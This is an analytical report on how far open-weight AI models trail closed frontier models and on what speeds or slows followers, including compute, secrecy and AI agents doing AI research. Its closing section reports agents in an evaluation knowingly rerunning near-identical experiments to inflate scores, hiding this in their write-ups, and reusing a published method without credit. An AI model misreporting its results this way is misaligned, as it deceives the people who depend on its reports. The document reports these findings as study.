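These figures come from a different method, which measures the time between a closed model first passing a benchmark threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing it. On several benchmarks, for example, o1-preview was first to pass a threshold on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The ECI gives R1 a lag of only 34 days. R1 scores almost four points higher than o1-preview on that index, so it is compared with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

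The most likely reason for the difference between public and private test results is that some developers tune their models to public questions or fail to remove them from the training data. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, names two tests of unfamiliar tasks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open-weight models are very far behind. Lambert presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but thinks it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

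Other factors could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Which model passes a threshold first also depends partly on luck, and closed companies usually have more models that could do it. These factors could explain some of the gap, but open-weight models do worse on private tests often enough that a lag estimated from public tests is probably too short.

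#### Cyber capabilities

The time followers take to match the leaders' hacking ability matters because defenders can use it to prepare. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous skill, its developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

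The second kind was a complete attack on a simulated company network. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in cyber skills. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks, and because a model with the necessary hacking skills may still stall on one if it cannot plan over a long period.

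AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. Followers had not yet shown that they could repeat those jumps.

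*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The lag may have grown again, though the two groups used different tests. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months, reported by The Decoder, falls between the two groups' figures.

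#### Other skills

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a model seven months behind lacked much of the improvement.

Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data collected by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For closed models this length doubled about every 5.5 months, so at any given moment they could handle tasks

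2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models could. How much this matters depends on the job. A user whose tasks take an hour may notice no difference, while one with a ten-hour task may find that only the closed model can do it.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

*How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a straight line to similar data and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3.

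Doubleword, an AI company, did not take the forecast seriously. When it repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was flat at just under five months. In a comparison dated December 3, the day given in the forecast, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

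In Mozilla's fitted trends, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. However, few open-weight models have METR results, so a couple of new results could change the slope considerably.

The evidence for a widening gap is no stronger. Epoch AI's average gap rose by a month between its two studies, and on the 17 benchmarks the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Mozilla found a gap of only 5 ECI points between the best closed and open-weight models on September 1, 2026, compared with an average of 8 earlier in the year. The gap narrows whenever a strong open-weight model appears and widens when the next strong closed model does, so any single measurement depends heavily on its date.

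Benchmark saturation also makes it hard to compare lags over several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divided the history into eras and chose separate benchmarks for each. This makes comparisons within each era fairer, but a change in the lag from one era to the next may come from the change of benchmarks.

Open-weight models have lagged by several months since 2024, with R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as brief exceptions on the ECI. The data show no clear trend in the lag.

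### The falling cost of an old capability

Epoch AI's table also includes estimates of training compute, so it can show how much less compute developers later needed to match GPT-4:

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 125.7 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7-fold |
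| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 131.2 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 23-fold |

The two savings correspond to about fivefold and sixfold a year. Both models were unusually compute-efficient, so they show what was possible rather than typical. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and the table leaves out the compute that went into those models. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.0.

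#### Estimates for the whole field

The best-known early estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which the same parameters and training text become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months means a yearly saving of

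2^(12 / 8) ≈ 2.8,

and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3.

Later estimates of three- to fourfold a year imply a halving every six to eight months, which is similar or slightly faster. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found a 50-fold fall among major developers at one modest level of performance.

The figure from Ho and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. The period they studied includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a gain that today's followers cannot repeat. The estimate also relies on how well models predict text, so it misses improvements, such as reasoning training, that mostly help models perform tasks.

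#### The NanoGPT speed contest

Keller Jordan's contest, where the Muon optimizer first appeared, gives a cleaner measurement because it holds almost everything fixed. Contestants must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. In May 2024, the starting program, by OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and about 2.2 minutes by late 2025.

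This is a 20-fold improvement, and no single idea accounts for it. Besides changing the optimizer, contestants changed how the model encodes position, the function inside each layer, how far back attention reaches, and the numerical precision of some calculations. Each contestant usually started from the previous record holder's published code and changed a few things. Fifty changes that each cut the time by 6% would together have about the same effect.

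The contest is probably the purest example of incremental research on record, since the code shows exactly what each entrant kept. It also shows diminishing returns. Contestants made training about 15 times as fast in the first eight months, but only about 1.4 times as fast over most of the following year.

Frontier developers should not expect the same gain. The original program was not built for speed, so some of the early savings were easy. Some changes make the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so the 20-fold gain in speed does not mean that training takes 20 times less compute. Contestants also train a small model to reach a set loss on one kind of text, and many changes that help small models fail on larger ones. Muon did work in much larger models, but only after Moonshot modified it.

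#### Reproducing GPT-2

Karpathy has also tracked the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. By his estimate, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

In July 2024, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672, using eight H100 chips for 24 hours. In January 2026, his nanochat project beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

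This figure combines better methods and data with cheaper computing, yet it is lower than most estimates for methods alone, possibly because GPT-2 was small. If other improvements grow with scale, as the advantage of transformers over LSTMs did, the savings should be largest for big models.

#### Running a model

Most people who want a capability only need to run a model that has it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

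Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in March 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Epoch AI's table when Anthropic released it almost nine months earlier, had scored 130.0. If each of Gemma's 27 billion parameters takes up half a byte, its weights need 13.5 gigabytes and would fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

Followers' models can also be much cheaper to use over the internet. AISI compared prices for two pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which depend on each company's profit margin as well as its costs. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

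### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods and cheaper chips improve the leaders' performance (the performance effect) as well as widening access for everyone else (the access effect). A falling cost may therefore not erode the leaders' advantage.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects fit together. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's budget, neither budget changes, and better methods make both three times as efficient each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after

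ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

By then the leader will still have ten times the follower's effective compute.

If budgets grow as well, the wait is shorter. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is one year behind if compute grows tenfold a year for both, but six months behind if it grows a hundredfold. A short lag can therefore result from fast growth across the whole field, even if the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's stays the same.

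Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They want those companies to test their models for new risks and share what they find, because others will be able to build similar models later. Governments and other defenders can use the time before then to prepare, and may have access to the leaders' better models.

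The argument depends on the assumptions that leaders can use a new method as well as followers can, and that more compute continues to produce better models. The first assumption is reasonable for published research but fails for distillation. The second fails for tasks with a maximum score, because once a model can do such a task perfectly, further efficiency gains only help others reach the same point.

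A leader's advantage may also offer little protection against some kinds of misuse. A model capable enough to help with a serious attack is still dangerous when a better one exists. The absolute level of capability matters most in such cases, and the access effect makes that level available to more people every year.

### What a lag combines

Incremental research is only one of the reasons followers catch up, and none of the lag estimates separates it from the others.

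Release timing has the most visible effect on estimates of how far followers lag. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until April 16, 2025. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model came 100 days after the release and 217 days after the announcement. If the announced version was as capable as the released one, counting from the release omits more than half of the lag. Leading developers also have models they never release, which the estimates leave out.

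Followers also use more compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored almost eight points higher. Some of that improvement must come from using nearly twice the compute.

Compared with the leader, however, Kimi K2.5 was cheap. It scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0, with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively attributes to GPT-5. If methods improve threefold a year across the field, the 173 days between the two releases account for a saving of

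3^(173 / 365) ≈ 1.7.

An error in the GPT-5 figure and the small difference in score may each explain part of the remaining factor of almost seven. Moonshot could have saved the rest through its own methods, designs borrowed from DeepSeek and others, training on rivals' outputs, or tuning the model for benchmarks. The 173-day lag is compatible with any mixture of these.

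## What slows followers down

Moonshot came within two ECI points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the training compute. That comparison covers only the final training run, which is usually a small part of what a developer spends on research. A follower also has to pay for the experiments that come before the run, and increasingly has to do them without the leader's papers.

### Compute

A follower that knows a method still needs the chips to use it. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spends more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, and that the gap is even wider for OpenAI. A published method can still spare a follower some of the experiments that went into developing it. How much this helps depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to experiments.

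Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how MiniMax, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and OpenAI divided that spending between final training runs and other R&D. MiniMax and Zhipu had disclosed their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
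|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" covers trials at various scales, basic research, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases.

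The two Chinese companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from training compute:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $7.4 million at 25% utilization and $2 an hour per chip. Denain and Wu allowed for pretraining utilization of roughly 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3, which put the cost of the same run between $4.0 million and $18.5 million.

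Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu put most of its compute into final runs, which suggests that borrowed knowledge cannot replace research. One likely reason is that a borrowed method still needs testing in its new setting. Zhipu, for example, had to adapt Muon before it worked well with latent attention.

Skipping the experiments would not have closed the gap. If MiniMax had spent its entire $141 million on final runs, that would still have been less than a third of what OpenAI spent on them in 2024. Zhipu would have spent less than half of OpenAI's total by doing the same.

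A weaker prediction is that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, even if they still need many. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

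Three companies are weak evidence in any case, and the figures have other problems:

- They measure money, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably smaller.
- Zhipu's total covers only computing services it bought from others. Adding its own hardware would make the share for final runs lower still.
- A follower may run experiments because it hopes to overtake the leader, and not because copying is difficult.
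- Nobody knows what MiniMax and Zhipu would have spent if they had learned nothing from others.

The figures therefore count against the idea that followers get their research for free, but they cannot show how much research borrowing saves.

Scarce compute also affects which ideas a follower can test. Some methods, such as the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scales, and a developer needs a lot of compute to discover those gains. But Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes developers to take risks on methods that save it, citing DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO. A leader has more to lose if such a method fails, because its training runs are many times larger.

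### Training time and borrowing in both directions

A follower needs about three months to train a model with a new pretraining method. At the frontier's recent pace of 1.1 ECI points a month, a leader gains more than three points in that time, which is more than the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.

Methods for the later stages of training delay followers less. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model it already had. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to sparse attention with less than a thousandth of the text it had used to train the model.

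Leaders also gain researchers and ideas from followers. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move to rich laboratories, especially from universities. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Publication now favours the leaders too. For example, OpenAI can read how DeepSeek's sparse attention works but doesn't publish how its own attention works.

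Economic research gives a rough idea of how much companies gain from each other's work. Epoch AI cites a paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but a benefit of that size seems unlikely to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

### Publication delays

Developers were already holding back results in the GPT-3 period. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after it finished training the model and could have published it four months sooner. DeepMind published the Gopher paper 12 months after training ended, and Cottier thinks nine of those months were avoidable. In both cases he allows three months to evaluate the model and write the paper. An employee at one laboratory told him that Google had probably delayed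 PaLM by a couple of months.

OpenAI seems to have waited partly to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to reduce "diffusion of objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier suspects DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

Cottier thinks both delays slowed followers significantly, but he does not estimate by how much. A team that needed only the GPT-3 paper could have started four months sooner. A team waiting for chips, as EleutherAI was, would have gained less.

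### Growing secrecy

In 2022 Cottier forecast, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers of language models would be more closed on average in every later year until transformative AI than they were then. The top three at the time were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. He expected the prestige and help with recruiting that come from publishing to matter less to developers than keeping their lead, protecting trade secrets, preventing misuse and avoiding regulators' attention.

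The forecast has held up well so far.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the changes, which include a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google published the transformer design in 2017, but one DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

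OpenAI no longer publishes its designs as it did for GPT-3, and its researchers write few academic papers for a company of its size. John Ioannidis of Stanford University examined 317 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion and found that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers or preprints, according to a report in a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their work, so it understates how much they share.

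The newspaper's interviews suggest why AI companies withhold research. Drug companies can patent what they publish, but patents give AI companies less protection. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta says nobody pays Google to use them.

Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a service. When Meta released version 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later, it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

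**Chinese laboratories.** Baidu abandoned its closed-model policy with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba has opened most of its models but kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu still describe their architectures in detail.

Cottier also expected some developers to react against secrecy. He was 70% confident that for the next five years, at least one developer would be able to match the best language models within a year and would want to spread the capability. DeepSeek and Moonshot have fulfilled that prediction, though in 2022 he had Meta in mind. He thought it more likely than not that this source of diffusion would shrink substantially after five years, because the leaders would be too far ahead or open developers would come to see release as too dangerous.

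Secrecy affects both how fast capabilities spread and how they spread. Cottier expected it to make incremental research more common relative to replication, since developers can't copy an architecture they haven't seen. He also expected more attempts to steal models, because stealing one may eventually cost a skilled attacker less than building one.

### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Secrecy now extends to outside safety assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for internal models. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

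METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions covered the analysis of what might hold back further progress. Readers therefore can't check that part of the argument.

A British parliamentary committee asked for METR's full report. Anthropic's Pip White refused on December 4, in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public, but not from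 a committee that has to judge the risks.

The redactions are some evidence that knowledge of methods still matters to followers, since Anthropic is well placed to know what would help its rivals. But a company has commercial reasons to protect its secrets even if they would not save a rival much time. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported that OpenAI as well as Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

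### Unreleased models

Delays also distort estimates of how far followers lag. Outsiders count from one release to another, but each developer had its model earlier than that. The relationship is

measured lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay,

where the true lag runs from the day the leader finished its model to the day the follower finished a comparable one.

GPT-3 and Gopher show how this works. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind finished Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. OpenAI waited seven months to publish and DeepMind waited 12, so the measured lag is

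14 + 12 − 7 = 19 months.

In this case the follower waited longer, so the measured lag is too long. Today, measured lags are probably too short. Makers of open-weight models have good reason to release quickly because their models soon become outdated, while leaders hold models back to run safety tests or use them internally. If a leader holds a model for four months and a follower releases after one, a measured lag of five months means a true lag of eight. Similarly, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so followers took longer to match it than the announcement dates suggest.

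Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees doubt that anyone can release such models safely, and some in the field want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

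Progress at the frontier also appears faster when internal models are counted. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress at Anthropic had jumped once and otherwise continued at its earlier pace. With internal models included, the pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one. If that continues, a five-month lag will represent almost twice as much progress as it used to.

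Release dates are the right way to measure the lag for someone worried about what hackers can download. Internal dates matter more for competition between developers, because a company can use a model in its own research before anyone outside sees it.

Keeping a model internal also slows followers because they cannot train on its outputs or study how it behaves. But they can still learn from a public result, such as the Riemann proof, that the capability exists, as they did with reasoning when OpenAI announced o1.

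### The case for withholding methods and limiting compute

In Cottier's case studies, followers gained more from settings and other details in papers than from published weights, which arrived too late to help the leading laboratories. The GPT-3 paper may have spread the most important lesson, that larger models worked much better. Some researchers considered the paper the real risk because it showed this to anyone with enough money. A leader that withholds such an insight makes each rival search for it, and most research compute goes to searching. Withholding also leaves the leader free to publish later, an option it loses once the idea is out.

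Cottier recommends protecting the whole diffusion cascade, including training software, datasets and details of how a developer divides work among its chips. But one company's secrecy slows followers for only a limited time unless others agree to keep the same things secret. For example, Nvidia gave away a substitute for the training software that OpenAI had kept private.

Limits on compute can slow followers down even when a method is public. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, so a government can restrict them far more easily than ideas. Epoch AI expects the gap between the United States and China not to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and China's slow progress in making its own chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening.

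Chinese companies can get around the controls to some extent by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on chips. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can do nine times as much with the same chips after two years. Restrictions therefore delay a given capability but do not prevent it permanently.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer's permission or giving the developer a chance to edit the results. The dispute over METR's report shows why this independence matters. Legislators are being asked to make decisions about AI while the most informative evidence stays inside the company. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. If the employees are right, secrecy hides problems from the people best placed to intervene.

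Releasing a model's weights also helps safety research, because researchers can then study its internal workings and retrain it freely, which a paid service usually doesn't allow. Meta and BigScience gave similar reasons for releasing OPT-175B and BLOOM. Meta's researchers argued that restricted access had held back work on bias, toxicity and reliability.

A third benefit is competition. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection. Zuckerberg's essay also argued that openness would benefit Meta commercially because outside developers would improve its models. Openness may also keep the field productive. The head of the start-up Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation (The Next Web,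 *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

A late enough release may provide these benefits with little effect on the race between leaders. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model appeared would speed up the top developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. That argument does not address misuse by people who could never have built the model themselves.

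Safety scrutiny does not always require publication. Byrne's committee asked for a confidential copy, which would let it examine the evidence without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals. But a confidential copy would not help independent researchers or competitors.

### Which measures affect incremental research

Incremental research needs a method to start from and enough compute to test changes and train a model. Measures that affect neither do little to slow it.

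| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on incremental research |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Copies of the finished model | Small: the developers of the nine early GPT-3-like models never had GPT-3's weights |
| Delaying or withholding papers | Knowledge of methods | Large if the idea is hard to find; small if a demonstration gives it away |
| Withholding code and data | Engineering shortcuts | Largest for small teams |
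| Keeping models internal | Outputs and demonstrations | Moderate: followers can still build on older published methods |
| Export controls on chips | Compute | Large: they limit experiments as well as final runs |
| Rules for training runs above a set size | Compute for the largest models | Small for followers whose runs fall below the threshold |

Export controls on chips restrict incremental research more than they restrict the use of open-weight models. A company with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one it has downloaded. Chip controls and decisions about releasing weights therefore affect different routes by which a capability spreads.

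Thresholds for training runs don't restrict most research compute. Denain and Wu note that people who discuss such thresholds usually mean the final run. At OpenAI, final runs accounted for only about a tenth of R&D compute spending. A follower could also use better methods to reach a restricted capability with a run below the threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A limit that applied only to the leading companies would let followers close the gap, but it would also leave followers fewer new results to build on. They could therefore catch up with the leading companies and still reach a given level of capability later than they would have without the limit.

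## AI agents that modify training methods

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. Anthropic's chief executive wants to limit how fast AI systems build better ones. Agents that can do AI research might also help developers who are behind catch up. In Cottier's case studies, expertise was the main obstacle after compute. If agents can do incremental research, a developer with enough chips may need fewer experts.

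### The experiment loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy (2026) describes a simple loop:

1. The agent edits the training code.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It checks whether the result improved.
4. It keeps or discards the change, then starts again.

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. According to Fortune (2026), the changes together made training 11% faster on a somewhat larger model. That is about half a percent per change. The Muon optimizer alone had improved the NanoGPT record by far more, though early gains in that contest were easier to find.

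The loop works best when a short run gives a reliable score. A five-minute run cannot show whether a change would help a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

### Reproducing human records

The NanoGPT contest left a public series of training scripts, each faster than the one before. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these steps into tests. An agent starts with one record holder's script and tries to match the speed of the next. Its score is

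fraction of speedup recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record).

If the old record was 5 minutes, the new one was 4, and the agent reached 4.6, it recovered 40% of the speedup.

In some runs the researchers also gave the agent hints about what the next record holder had changed. The ranges below are for OpenAI's o3-mini and cover five ways of organizing the agent's search:

| Hint | Speedup recovered |
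|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Description in ordinary language | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the new code) | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini about twice as much as a short paper did. The form in which a leader publishes a method could therefore matter a lot to a follower using such an agent. But DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

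The researchers also had o3-mini build on its own code instead of starting each step from a human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second step from the human script, it recovered about 60% of that speedup, so flaws in its earlier code were limiting its later progress. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming.

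### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing AI agents with human researchers on cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. If that stopped being true, there would be no budget at which people matched the agent, and the horizon would be undefined.

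To estimate the human cost on NanoGPT, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and improved the speed by 9.8% in total, or

142 / 9.8 ≈ 14.5 hours per 1%.

METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other records and settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Each agent started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. It could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. METR then reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary and one fast run can be mistaken for an improvement.

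Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. For that money, people would have gained

3,300 / 2,500 ≈ 1.3%,

and so did the agent. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran the solutions.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. At $10,000 per 1%, it would be $14,400. By METR's rough estimate, people have put $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, so even a $14,400 horizon is small by comparison.

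The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's new system for loading data but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected several changes that were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish.

METR started from a recent record to prevent the agents from recalling later ones. In earlier runs from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 had explicitly used improvements it remembered from the contest. An agent that remembers a published method can still be useful to a follower, but its success is not evidence that it can discover new methods.

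### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested discovery more directly with an evaluation called InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a method for the later stages of training, which had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

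On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. The method also seems to have come from techniques in Sol's existing knowledge. Owen's longer report of the same title (2026) gives 2% for Fable 5, effectively no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. The best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. A follower that relied on such agents would still need someone who could check their work.

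Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These agents had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a published one, though Epoch AI has so far tested only one method.

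### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips.

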